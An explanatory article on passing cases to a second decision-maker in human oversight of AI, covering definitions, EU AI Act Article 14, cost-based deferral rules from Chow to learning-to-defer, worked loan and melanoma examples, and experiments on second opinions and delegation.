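# Passing cases to a second decision-maker in human oversight of AI: benefits, over-delegation and the cost of deferral

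## What it means to pass a case to a second decision-maker

Human oversight of AI means that people watch an AI system and step in when its output could do harm. In the simplest design, one person reviews each output and accepts or overrides it. Some designs also let that person pass the case to someone else to decide. The second person can catch mistakes that the first would miss, but passing cases on takes time and money, and people can do it too often or too rarely.

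Suppose a loan officer works at a bank where an AI system scores applications. The system recommends rejecting a self-employed applicant whose income varies from month to month. The officer doubts the recommendation but is not sure it is wrong. The applicant's tax returns show three good years, and the low score may reflect two months of low income. She can accept the rejection, override it and grant the loan, or send the file to a colleague who knows more about self-employed borrowers. If she sends it, the colleague decides, the bank pays for the colleague's time, and the applicant waits.

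The officer is the *first overseer*, the person who sees the AI's output first and may accept it, override it or pass the case on. Her colleague is the *second decision-maker*, the person, or sometimes the AI system, that decides a case after it has been passed on. *Deferral* means passing a case to the second decision-maker.

In a *consultation*, unlike a deferral, the officer phones her colleague for an opinion but makes the decision herself. The difference affects who answers for the result and what can go wrong. An officer who consults can ignore good advice, whereas after a deferral the colleague's ruling stands even if the officer would have been right.

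### Deferral as a kind of intervention

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task, and divides it into monitoring and intervention. Monitoring means continuously checking the system's behaviour and outputs against a benchmark, such as a performance threshold, a legal standard or a professional norm. Intervention is what the overseer does when monitoring reveals a risk. The paper's examples include correcting an output, halting a process, flagging a case, escalating a decision and retraining the system. Deferral belongs with escalating a decision. Flagging alone is weaker, because the first decision-maker may still decide the case.

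The two processes form a loop with four steps: monitor, assess the risk, decide, and intervene. The loan officer reads the score and the file (monitor), judges that a wrong rejection is a real possibility (assess), chooses to send the file to her colleague (decide), and sends it (intervene). The colleague then has to start his own loop with the same file and perhaps the officer's note.

Gaube and colleagues also separate three layers of oversight. In the real-time layer, people deal with single outputs. In the systemic layer, developers look at how the system behaves over many cases, and in the compliance layer, officers enforce legal and contractual duties. A real-time overseer who finds a risk she cannot handle can raise it with the developers. This is useful, but it is not deferral in the sense used here, because this applicant still needs an answer now, even though the developers may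 fix the scoring of self-employed applicants next month.

The framework includes preconditions for each process. For monitoring to work, the overseer must have the right information, notice the cues that matter, and interpret them correctly. For intervention to work, she must have the authority, skill and willingness to act, and the action must be feasible given its effort, cost and urgency. Deferral is more demanding because most of these conditions must hold for two people. The officer must notice that something is off and have permission to send the file. Her colleague must get the information that raised the doubt, know more than she does or at least make different mistakes, and have time to review the file.

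Formal authority to change an algorithm's decision is not enough, as a Polish case shows. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, describes an algorithm that Poland's public employment service used between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Client advisers could override the algorithm's choice, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or forbade it. The case concerns overriding, but it gives no reason to think that an option to pass cases on would have worked better under the same managers.

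A second person can also blur responsibility. Gaube and colleagues turned their framework into a template for documenting who oversees what, and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. In the hiring case, writing down the roles revealed a risk that two formally designated overseers would each leave the problem to the other. The air traffic case includes a similar risk of unclear responsibilities between controllers and their supervisors. Experts identified these risks at the design stage. The framework, which came out of a research seminar, does not measure how often such failures happen or whether escalation reduces errors.

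### Free deferral, flag-restricted deferral and automatic referral

Organisations can set different limits on which cases the first overseer passes on. Under *free deferral*, she may pass on any case she likes. Under *flag-restricted deferral*, she may pass on only the cases that a rule or model has marked, but she doesn't have to. The bank might mark every application whose score falls close to the cut-off, for example, or every file with conflicting income records. Under *automatic referral*, a rule sends the case on and she has no choice. For example, every loan above a certain sum might go to a senior officer.

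These arrangements differ in whose judgement picks out the difficult cases. Free deferral depends on the officer's own sense of doubt, so it fails when she is wrong but confident. A flag can draw her attention to a case that she would not have doubted, but it also prevents her from passing on any case that it misses. If the flag marks only scores near the cut-off and the system scores the self-employed applicant far below it, the officer cannot refer the file, however strong her doubts. Under automatic referral, she can neither choose to refer a case nor keep one that the system refers.

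An invented month's work at the bank illustrates the remaining terms. The officer handles 200 applications. She decides 170 herself and gets 153 right. She passes the other 30 to her colleague, who gets 24 right. The *deferral rate*, the share of all cases passed on, is 15 per cent. *Final accuracy*, the share of all cases decided correctly after the second decision-maker has ruled, is 177 out of 200, or 88.5 per cent. Because the deferral rate is a share of all cases, if a flag marks 40 of the 200 files and she passes on half of those, her rate is 10 per cent, not 50.

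*Deferral cost* is what one deferral costs in time, money or delay, measured in the same unit as the cost of an error. Suppose a deferral costs 50 euros, a wrong loan decision costs 400, and the officer would have got 18 of the 30 files right alone. Her colleague got 24 right, so the deferrals avoided six errors, worth 2,400 euros, at a cost of 1,500. They were worthwhile overall, but some may not have been. If the colleague was no more likely than the officer to be right on ten of the files, deferring those ten cost 500 euros without reducing the expected number of errors.

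Sending those ten files is *over-delegation*, which means passing on cases whose expected reduction in error cost is smaller than the deferral cost. Because the definition uses the expected reduction, a deferral may have been sensible when the officer made it even if it changed nothing, and may have been over-delegation even if it happened to correct an error.

*Over-reliance* means the first overseer accepts the AI's output when it is wrong, and *under-reliance* means they reject it when it is right. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) reviews evidence that some people miss errors because they trust automated output too readily, while others override accurate output because they trust it too little or trust themselves too much.

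A case that the officer passes on counts as neither, since she has not accepted or rejected anything. This can mislead anyone who compares designs, because people who can defer may well accept fewer wrong outputs simply by making fewer decisions. Evaluators can tell whether the whole arrangement improved only by weighing final accuracy against the deferral rate and the cost of deferral.

### From AI to human, from human to human, from human to AI

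"Deferral" also covers cases that travel in quite different directions, and research findings from one direction need not hold in another.

In the AI-to-human chain, the system decides the cases it can handle and leaves the rest to a person. Sterz and colleagues describe a version that uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that produces a set of possible answers instead of one. The method guarantees that the probability of the set containing the correct answer is at least a level fixed in advance. If the set holds only one answer, it takes effect without human involvement; otherwise a person chooses. For certain tasks, accuracy was higher when the person had to choose from the set. In the terms above, this is automatic referral with the AI as the first decision-maker.

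An automated system hands a case to a person only if someone has designed it to. The EDPS warns against assuming that systems will pass on unusual cases, because a system can register high uncertainty and still issue a decision, particularly if it has no explicit way to defer. The EDPS gives the example of a welfare system, which should alert an official, and transfer control where necessary, when income records conflict with the income an applicant declared.

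In the human-to-human chain, the first overseer sees the AI's output and then passes the case to another person, as the loan officer does with her colleague.

In the human-to-AI chain, a person hands the decision to the AI, which becomes the second decision-maker. The person gives up the decision and may do so before seeing any answer. This differs slightly from accepting the AI's recommendation, which the person has seen and could have refused.

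Most studies concern the AI-to-human or the human-to-AI chain, and their results carry over to the human-to-human chain only with care. An AI system usually passes on a case because of a computed quantity, which designers can test and adjust, whereas an officer's doubt may shift with her workload or her fear of being blamed. When a person delegates to an AI, it answers almost at once and has no opinion of the person who sent the case. A human colleague has a queue. He may know what the officer thinks and hesitate to contradict her, and he may have learned the job from the same manual and so make the same mistakes. The arithmetic of costs and errors should apply to two humans without much trouble, but it is much less safe to assume that a measured deferral rate, or a measured effect on how carefully people work, will carry over.

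A second decision-maker may repeat the first one's mistakes if both share the same bias. The EDPS summarises field experiments by Gaudeul and colleagues for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, with 1,400 professionals in human resources and credit lending. Some participants received AI recommendations and others did not. One of the AI systems was designed to mitigate bias and the other was not. Participants showed no tendency to follow the fair recommendations over the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. The study did not test deferral, but a second loan officer works for the same bank as the first, and if both lean towards what they take to be the bank's interest, passing the file along will not remove the bias.

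### What the EU AI Act requires of overseers

Organisations in the European Union will not be free to arrange oversight entirely as they like. Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, count credit scoring among the high-risk uses, together with certain uses in hiring, education, medicine and public administration. They reprint the article in full. Under its fourth paragraph, the system must reach the deployer (the organisation that uses it) in a form that enables the overseers, as appropriate and proportionate, to do the following:

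- understand its capacities and limitations and monitor its operation;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the Act calls automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe stop.

The list includes accepting and overriding the system's output, but not passing a case to a colleague. It doesn't forbid passing cases on, but a bank can satisfy the paragraph without giving its loan officers that option. Deployers must also assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to SpringLex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024), a copy of the official text. A colleague to turn to might count as support, though the Act does not specify this.

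It will also be hard to tell whether a given arrangement complies. Langer and colleagues point out that an auditor can easily check that there is a stop button, but finding out whether overseers detect and correct errors takes an expensive experiment. An option to defer would raise the same difficulty, since an auditor can learn little about how people use it from seeing it on the screen.

Article 14 does require a second person in one situation. Its fifth paragraph covers remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies people at a distance, for instance by matching faces on camera against a database. The deployer may not take any action or decision based on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or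 asylum uses if it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

This rule requires both people to say yes, so a single refusal blocks any action. It is not deferral, because the first person does not hand over the decision and the second cannot settle the case alone. The rule protects strongly against a false match but sometimes blocks a true one. It is closer to what the EDPS calls the four-eyes principle, which comes in two forms. In the sequential form, a second operator reviews the first one's decision and confirms or challenges it. In the parallel form, two operators judge the case at the same time without knowing each other's view, so neither judgement influences the other. Double reading of mammograms, where two radiologists assess the same images, is a similar practice in medicine. The word "separately" in Article 14 suggests independent judgement, but the provision does not expressly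 require that the second person be unaware of the first one's conclusion.

As of October 2026, none of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of 8 July 2026, postponed them. Its preamble cites delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national authorities and assessment procedures. Previously, all of the Act's rules were due to apply by 2 August 2027. The wording of Article 14 is unchanged. The article will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit scoring and remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems that fall under the product legislation in Annex I.

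A system already on the market or in service before the relevant date comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception, and their providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes. A private bank that installs its scoring system in 2026 and makes no significant change to the design could therefore keep using it after December 2027 without Article 14 ever applying to its loan officers.

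## When passing a case on is worth its cost

The loan officer is choosing between two expected costs. Let q₁ be the chance that she gets a file wrong if she decides it herself, and L the cost of an error. Keeping the file then has an expected cost of q₁L. If she passes it on, her colleague has a chance q₂ of getting it wrong and the bank also pays the deferral cost c, so the expected cost is q₂L + c. Passing the file on is cheaper when q₁L > q₂L + c, or, dividing by L and rearranging, when

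q₁ − q₂ > c/L.

Passing a case on is worth its cost if the colleague lowers the chance of error by more than the cost of a deferral divided by the cost of an error. The bank puts these costs at 50 and 400 euros, so the threshold is 12.5 percentage points. Across the officer's 30 referrals the reduction was 20 points, so they were worth the cost.

With rounder numbers, suppose an error costs 100 units, a deferral costs 10, and the colleague errs on 8 per cent of files. The officer should then defer when q₁, her chance of error after seeing the AI's output, exceeds 0.18. If her confidence is accurate, she should keep a file when she is 85 per cent sure of her answer and pass it on when she is 80 per cent sure. The AI affects this decision only through q₁, so if a better system makes her more accurate, fewer files are worth passing on.

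The rule extends to any number of possible decision-makers. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form, which is to choose whoever has the lowest expected error cost plus fee. A junior colleague whose fee is only 4 but who errs on 20 per cent of files has an expected total cost of 24, against 18 for the colleague whose fee is 10 and who errs on 8 per cent, so the colleague with the higher fee is the better choice. Likewise, advice is worth its fee to a given decision-maker exactly when it is expected to reduce error cost by more than that fee.

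### Chow's reject rule

The deferral rule is older than the study of AI oversight. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, treated reading badly printed characters as a problem in statistical decision theory. The machine could name a character or reject it. Chow assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct readings, and looked for the system with the lowest expected risk. If the weights are L for an error, c for a rejection and 0 for a correct reading, the machine should reject whenever q₁L > c, which is the deferral rule with q₂ = 0. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, credit the cost-based model to a paper Chow published in 1970. In the model's familiar form, the machine rejects when the probability of its best guess falls below 1 − t, where t = c/L.

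Setting q₂ to zero means assuming that whoever receives the rejected character always reads it correctly. That may be nearly true of a clerk looking at a smudged digit, but it is a poor assumption about a second loan officer. With the numbers above, a bank following Chow's rule would send on every file with q₁ above 0.10 and lose money on each one between 0.10 and 0.18.

This is easy to fix if the colleague errs equally often on every file. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, prove that rejection and deferral are equivalent when the second decision-maker's expected loss is constant, because the cost of deferral can include that loss. The bank would set the cost of a deferral at 18 instead of 10 and then apply Chow's rule. The fix fails when q₂ varies from file to file.

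Some organisations can't put a price on a deferral at all, since the delay comes in days and the error in euros. They can set a limit instead. Chow's 1957 paper already considered minimising errors for a given rejection rate, and Franc and colleagues show that pricing rejections, capping them, and guaranteeing a maximum error rate on the cases the system keeps all lead to the same strategy. A cap therefore implies a price. If the bank has room for 30 referrals a month, it should send the 30 files with the largest values of q₁ − q₂. Suppose the difference on the thirtieth is 0.20. With L at 100, the bank is behaving as if a deferral cost about 20, whatever its accounts show. (The true cost may also rise as the colleague's queue grows, which the simple rule ignores.)

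### The colleague's error rate on the files that reach him

The officer should set q₂ to her colleague's chance of error on the particular file. His average over all the bank's files is usually too low, because she keeps the easy ones. If he errs on 8 per cent of ordinary files but on 25 per cent of the hard ones he receives, the threshold for the hard files rises from 0.18 to 0.35. An officer who is only 70 per cent sure of her answer should then keep the file. If she relies on the 8 per cent figure, she will over-delegate by passing on every hard file with q₁ between 0.18 and 0.35. At q₁ = 0.25, for example, the bank pays 10 to replace one person with a 25 per cent chance of error with another who has the same chance.

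The two people's mistakes may also be linked. Montreuil and colleagues use an example in which one decision-maker errs 10 per cent of the time when a reference decision-maker is right and 60 per cent of the time when the reference is wrong. If the reference is wrong on 20 per cent of cases, the other's overall error rate is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6, or 20 per cent. If the officer is the reference, her colleague is the other decision-maker, and the 10 and 60 per cent rates hold for every case, his chance of error rises with hers, as q₂ = 0.1 + 0.5q₁. With c/L at 0.10, she should then defer only when q₁ exceeds 0.40. Someone who knew only his overall error rate of 20 per cent would set the threshold at 0.30.

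So doubt alone is not enough reason to pass a case on. Madras and colleagues describe a model for detecting melanoma that is inaccurate on tumours without pigment. If the doctor who would take over these cases is even less accurate on them, the model should decide despite its uncertainty. The same reasoning applies to bias. A second decision-maker who is biased against one group has a higher q₂ for that group, so a less biased first decision-maker should pass on fewer of that group's cases.

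### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

A single L treats all errors alike. Suppose instead that a general practitioner reviews an AI system's reading of a photograph of a mole. She can send the patient home, have the mole removed, or pass the case to a dermatologist. Missing a melanoma costs 100, an unnecessary removal 10 and a deferral 4, and the dermatologist is always right. If p is the probability of melanoma, the expected costs are:

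- 100p if she sends the patient home;
- 10(1 − p) if she has the mole removed;
- 4 if she defers.

Deferring is better than sending the patient home when p is above 4 per cent, and better than removal when p is below 60 per cent. She should therefore defer when p is between 4 and 60 per cent, and otherwise decide alone.

Referral saves most at p = 1/11, or about 9 per cent, which is near the low end of the band. That is the point at which, without a dermatologist, she should switch from sending patients home to removing moles. Either choice has an expected cost of about 9.1 there, and referral saves about 5.1 of that after the fee. At 50 per cent, where she is most uncertain about the diagnosis, removal has an expected cost of only 5, so referral saves 1. If referral cost more than 9.1, she should never refer anyone.

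If the dermatologist misses 5 per cent of melanomas and orders removal of 10 per cent of harmless moles, a deferral costs 4 + 5p + (1 − p), or 5 + 4p. It is then worth making only when the probability of melanoma is between about 5 and 36 per cent. This band is narrower than the one for a perfect dermatologist, mostly at the upper end, where removal is already a fairly safe choice with a low expected cost and a fallible second doctor has little to add.

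When the two kinds of error cost the same and the reviewer is perfect, the band runs symmetrically from c/L to 1 − c/L. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, study automatic referral with two such thresholds. The system decides the cases with very low or very high scores and sends the rest to a reviewer. They assume that the reviewer is perfect and that the scores are calibrated, meaning that, for example, 95 per cent of all cases scored 0.95 are positive. Reviewing a case with score p then avoids an expected min(p, 1 − p) errors, so an organisation with a fixed review budget should review the cases closest to 0.5. Muric and Minton leave unequal error costs for later work, and with the practitioner's costs, following this advice would send the wrong patients to the dermatologist.

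Muric and Minton also simulated 10,000 cases at a time, with most scores bunched near 0 or 1. Few cases in such data are ambiguous, so widening the band soon brings diminishing returns. They report that moving the upper threshold made little difference to the number of correct results. But their formula counts only true positives, and it counts a positive case above the lower threshold as found whether the reviewer or the system decides it, so the upper threshold cannot affect that count. The upper threshold does affect false positives, all of which come from cases above it. An organisation that tuned its thresholds on true positives alone would therefore see no benefit in checking high scores.

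### Deferrals that turn out to be unnecessary

Most sensible deferrals leave the decision unchanged. Suppose an officer has a 30 per cent chance of error on each of 100 files and her colleague has an 8 per cent chance, with an error costing 100 and a deferral 10. She should defer all of them, because the expected cost per file is 30 if she decides and 18 if she defers. If each decision is a plain yes or no and the two make mistakes independently, the colleague will correct about 28 of her errors, get about 6 files wrong that she would have got right, and reach the same answer on the rest. A manager reviewing the files afterwards could call more than 70 of the deferrals unnecessary or harmful. Yet together they reduce the expected number of errors by 22, which saves 2,200 at a cost of 1,000.

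An error on a file the officer kept does not prove that she should have deferred. On files where q₁ is 0.15, she will get 15 in every 100 wrong, but she should still decide alone because passing on all 100 would cost 1,000 and save only 700.

A fair judgement of whether a reviewer was right to pass a file on has to be based on what she could have known at the time. This means grouping files that looked alike when she sent them and comparing her error rate across the group with the second decision-maker's. It helps if she records her provisional decision first, because otherwise nobody can tell what she would have decided.

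Real over-delegation can come from misjudging q₁. Suppose the officer's true chance of error on a certain type of file is 12 per cent, but anxiety leads her to estimate it at 25. She defers, and the bank loses 6 on each deferral because it pays 10 to reduce the expected cost of errors by 4. If her true chance of error is 30 per cent and she estimates it at 10, she keeps the file, and the bank forgoes a net saving of 12. Her estimate doesn't have to be exact. If she estimates a true 30 per cent at 60, she still correctly defers, because both figures are above the break-even point of 18 per cent. Misjudging the colleague's accuracy has similar effects, and an officer who overestimates it will pass on too many files.

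Overconfidence can do more damage per file than excessive caution, though caution may well affect many more files. With a colleague who errs on 8 per cent of files, a needless deferral loses at most 18, when the officer would certainly get the file right herself. A failure to defer loses up to 82, when she would certainly get it wrong.

A classifier's estimates of its own error rates can also be wrong. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. The result concerns classifiers, but a bank could try something similar with its officers. If they were overconfident about self-employed applicants and too cautious about salaried ones, the bank could require less doubt before a self-employed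 applicant is referred. The bank would need outcome data to find such a pattern, and the change would work only if the pattern were stable.

### What a flag blocks and what it lets through

If the officer can pass on only flagged files, she makes fewer deferrals that would have wasted money, but also fewer that would have corrected a mistake. Which effect is larger depends on how many of her errors the flag catches and how freely she would have passed files on without the restriction.

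Suppose the officer handles 1,000 files and would get 100 wrong if she decided them all. She has doubts about 70 of those 100, and about 240 files that she would have got right. Her colleague gets 10 per cent of the files he receives wrong, whichever ones she sends. As before, an error costs 100 and a deferral costs 10. Passing on a file that she would have got wrong then saves 80 on average, which is the 100 for her error less 10 for the colleague's expected errors and 10 for the deferral. Passing on a file that she would have got right loses 20 on average. Under free deferral she sends all 310, and the bank gains 70 × 80 − 240 × 20, or 800.

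Adding a flag that blocks three-quarters of the needless deferrals leaves 60 of the 240. If the flag catches a share s of her errors, and the same share of the errors she doubts, the gain becomes 5,600s − 1,200. This exceeds the gain from free deferral if s is above 36 per cent.

The answer changes if the officer is better at telling which of her decisions are wrong. Suppose she doubts the same 70 errors but only 80 of the files she would have got right. Free deferral now gains 4,000. If the flag again blocks three-quarters of the needless deferrals, it gains 5,600s − 400, where s is the share of her errors it catches. It therefore has to catch at least 79 per cent of her errors to do better than free deferral.

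| Share of her errors the flag catches | Gain with the flag, officer who doubts too much | Gain with the flag, discerning officer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −80 | 720 |
| 40% | 1,040 | 1,840 |
| 60% | 2,160 | 2,960 |
| 80% | 3,280 | 4,080 |
| 100% | 4,400 | 5,200 |
| *Free deferral, no flag* | *800* | *4,000* |

All of these gains would shrink if an officer and her colleague tended to make the same mistakes. If the colleague repeated 60 per cent of her errors, each useful deferral would save 30 instead of 80. The officer who doubts too much would then lose the bank 2,700 under free deferral, and even a flag that caught all her errors would gain only 900.

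The share in the table refers to the officer's errors, not the AI's. A flag that marks files on which the AI is uncertain may catch many of the AI's mistakes and still miss the officer's. When the AI is confidently wrong and the officer is inclined to accept its output, the file is not flagged and the error goes through. The flag also marks files on which the AI is uncertain but the officer has no trouble, which achieves nothing.

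Any flag is also limited to the information the system holds. In Madras and colleagues' model of deferral, the second decision-maker has data that the automated model lacks, and Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give privacy as one reason for this. They describe deciding when to defer without seeing that information as the hard task. In both papers, the person who receives the case has the extra information, but the first overseer may have some too. If the self-employed applicant has told the officer about a large contract that starts next month, her doubt about the rejection rests on information that a flag computed from the application form cannot use.

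A flag might also make her look again at some of the 30 errors she did not doubt, and each one she then passes on saves another 80. But the bank could get this benefit by showing her the flags while still letting her refer unflagged files. The restriction only blocks those referrals, so it is worth having only when the unflagged files she would otherwise refer lose more than they save.

### Training a model with the same loss

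Computer scientists have turned the deferral rule into a training method called learning to defer. Most of this work concerns AI models that pass cases to humans. The model combines a classifier, which predicts the answer, with a rejector, which determines whether the AI or a human decides.

In Mozannar and Sontag's version, the loss on a case the model keeps is 1 if the classifier is wrong and 0 if it is right. The loss on a case it defers is 1 if the human expert is wrong and 0 if the expert is right, plus a deferral cost if the designer includes one. Training aims to minimise the average loss. Since an error counts as 1, the deferral cost equals the ratio c/L. Mozannar and Sontag prove that, with no deferral cost, the best rejector defers whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier's best guess. Adding the deferral cost gives the rule derived above, and replacing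 the entire loss on a deferred case with a constant gives Chow's rule.

Standard training methods can't minimize the correct loss directly because they need a smooth function, and this loss jumps between 0 and 1. Mozannar and Sontag treat "defer" as one more label, so the classifier spreads its probability over the ordinary labels and "defer". They replace the original loss with a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss, that always rewards probability on the correct label and also rewards probability on "defer" if the expert got that case right.

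Suppose that a case is positive with probability 0.7 and the expert is right 90 per cent of the time on cases like it. At the optimum, the model's outputs are proportional to 0.7 for positive, 0.3 for negative and 0.9 for defer. Dividing by their sum gives about 0.37, 0.16 and 0.47. Defer has the highest value, so the model defers, as the rule requires. The surrogate is consistent, meaning that with enough data and a flexible enough model, minimising it leads to the same decisions as minimising the original loss.

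The option to defer can change what a model should learn, as well as which cases it should keep. Mozannar and Sontag show that the simpler approach, training the classifier alone and comparing its accuracy with a separate estimate of the expert's, can fail when the model is limited. In their example, the data contain a large group of cases that the expert always gets right and a smaller group whose classes a straight line can separate. A linear classifier trained on all the data may fit neither group. If it is trained together with the rejector, which decides which cases to pass on, it can leave the large group to the expert and fit the small one properly.

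In *Who Should Predict?*, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) built a setting in which a linear classifier and a linear rejector could together make no errors, but every earlier method they tested failed to find a good pair. Consistency guarantees do not prevent this failure, because they assume a model of unlimited flexibility. They also proved that no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find a pair that does even slightly better than a coin toss, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. They propose an exact optimisation method for problems of moderate size and a new surrogate loss for larger ones. The exact method can also include constraints, such as a cap on the share of cases that go to the human. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) have since extended such guarantees to several experts, each with their own cost.

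A system trained with a plausible loss can still break the rule. Montreuil and colleagues consider a system that chooses both an expert and whether to buy advice for that expert. One expert costs 0.10 without advice and 0.90 with it, and the other costs 0.20 either way. The right choice is the first expert without advice. But one natural surrogate loss, which multiplies a loss for choosing the expert by a loss for choosing the advice, favors the second expert. This happens because the 0.90 still counts against the first expert, even though the right choice leaves the advice out.

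The experimental support comes mainly from benchmarks and simulated people. Madras and colleagues ran their tests on partly synthetic data because real decisions were hard to obtain and evaluate. They simulated an accurate decision-maker, a strongly biased one and an inconsistent one, and reported that learning to defer made the combined system more accurate, less biased or both. Mozannar and Sontag used some real human labels for images but synthetic experts for chest X-rays. These tests treat the human as a fixed source of answers, so they do not show how a person would respond to receiving only the cases a model has declined.

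In principle, the same loss could train a flag for the loan officer, using her past decisions instead of the classifier's. The bank would need files that she and her colleague had each decided independently, and the correct answer for each file. The correct answers are the hardest to get, because the bank never finds out whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid.

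## Experiments in which people choose when to consult or delegate

The deferral rule assumes that the loan officer can estimate her own chance of error and her colleague's. Several experiments let people choose when to consult or delegate, and their choices give some idea of how good such estimates are. The experiments differ from the officer's situation in important ways, because in some a second person only gives an opinion, and in others people hand over the decision but mostly to an AI.

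### A second opinion on every case

*Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) reports three experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The researchers preregistered all three, recording their planned analyses before collecting the data. Participants judged whether each of 20 film reviews of 280 to 300 words was positive or negative. They always saw the verdict of an AI model, which was right on 15 reviews and wrong on 5. Participants made every final decision, so the experiments concern consultation rather than delegation.

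The second opinions came from a pilot in which 34 workers judged the same reviews without seeing the AI's verdicts. Lu and colleagues then picked three workers who agreed with the AI on about 77 per cent of reviews, three on 50 per cent and three on 30 per cent. In the first experiment, 428 participants saw the AI's verdict either alone or with the judgement of a worker from one of these groups.

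Over-reliance fell and under-reliance rose in all three groups that saw second opinions. With the peers who agreed most with the AI, over-reliance fell by 12 percentage points and under-reliance rose by 6. The AI got 5 reviews wrong and 15 right, so the fall in over-reliance added 0.6 of a correct judgement and the rise in under-reliance removed 0.9. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. If the two effects stayed the same size, second opinions of this kind would raise accuracy only when the AI was right less than about 66 per cent of the time.

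Participants seem to have treated disagreement as a reason to distrust the AI without working out who was right. When one of the high-agreement peers contradicted the AI, the odds that the participant followed the AI were about 70 per cent lower than with no second opinion, and the drop was almost the same whether the AI was right or wrong. Agreement did not make participants follow the AI more. According to Lu and colleagues, participants spent only 5 to 8 seconds on each review, far too little to read nearly 300 words, so they may have relied on the peer's verdict instead of reading. Lu and colleagues consider this pace realistic for people who label data online, but a loan officer reviewing a file would presumably take longer.

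The three sets of peers also differed in accuracy. Their rates of agreement with the AI's correct and incorrect verdicts imply that the high-agreement peers were right on about 72 per cent of reviews, the middle set on 52 per cent and the low-agreement set on 42 per cent, which is worse than chance. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate the peers' agreement with the AI from their accuracy, or from how far they shared the AI's errors.

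The low-agreement set shows how much it matters who makes the final decision. Participants who saw these peers' opinions could ignore them, and their accuracy did not fall significantly in the first experiment. If they had deferred every review to the same peers, final accuracy would have been 42 per cent.

In the second experiment, with 516 new participants, Lu and colleagues showed people the same judgements but told some that the judgements came from another worker and others that they came from a second AI model. The label made no significant difference overall. Under-reliance rose in all four groups that saw second opinions, over-reliance fell in three of them, and two had significantly lower accuracy than the control group. The result suggests that people respond similarly to similar advice from either source, but it doesn't show whether they would be equally willing to let either one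 decide.

### A second opinion on request

Much of the harm in these experiments came from peers who contradicted the AI when it was right. People might avoid some of that harm by asking for a second opinion only when they suspect a mistake. In the third experiment, 336 new participants judged the same reviews. One group could not see second opinions, and the other two could click a button to see the judgement of a high-agreement or a low-agreement peer.

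Only 34 per cent of the high-agreement group and 39 per cent of the low-agreement group used the option to ask even once in 20 reviews. In the preregistered comparison of whole groups, having the option significantly increased under-reliance. Over-reliance fell, but neither that fall nor the change in accuracy was significant.

Lu and colleagues obtained a more favourable result in an exploratory analysis that matched the 31 participants who had asked a high-agreement peer at least once with control participants of similar age, education and other characteristics. Over-reliance was significantly lower among those who asked, at 47 per cent against 61 per cent. Their accuracy was 73 per cent against 69 per cent, but this difference was not significant. These figures imply that under-reliance was about 20 per cent in one group and 21 per cent in the other, so asking did not have its usual side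 effect of increasing under-reliance. That side effect did appear among the 44 people who had asked a low-agreement peer.

This is thin evidence that asking helps. The 31 people selected themselves, and matching on background cannot rule out that they were more careful. Under-reliance also rose in the high-agreement group as a whole but apparently not among those who asked, so the rise seems to have come mainly from people who never saw a second opinion. The offer alone may have made them doubt the AI, or the groups may have differed by chance.

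People also did little better than chance at asking about the AI's mistakes. In the high-agreement group, those who used the button asked on 51 per cent of the reviews the AI got wrong and 47 per cent of those it got right. In the low-agreement group, the figures were 43 and 37 per cent. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.086). The AI was wrong on a quarter of the reviews, so 25 per cent of random requests would have been about a mistake, compared with about 27 per cent of the actual requests.

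However, participants should ask for an opinion on the cases they would get wrong themselves, rather than those the AI gets wrong, and they may have asked about reviews they found hard for reasons unrelated to whether the AI was right. Lu and colleagues suggest that a system could instead decide when to show an opinion, for example based on the AI's confidence score.

A rough calculation, based on the mix of reviews that people asked about, suggests that if each request had been a deferral, the high-agreement peers would have been right about 71 per cent of the time. The matched control participants, who had only the AI to help them, were right on 69 per cent of all reviews. Passing on nearly half the reviews would therefore have avoided about two errors per hundred deferrals, which is worthwhile only if a deferral costs less than 2 per cent of what an error costs. The gain would be larger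 if people were less accurate than usual on the reviews they asked about. The low-agreement peers would have been right on about 43 per cent, so deferring to them would almost certainly have added errors.

### Giving up the decision

*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) comes closer to a real handover. Its 292 participants predicted other people's scores on a maths test. For each prediction, they chose a recommendation from either a statistical model or another person. One group had to submit the recommendation unchanged, and the other could adjust it.

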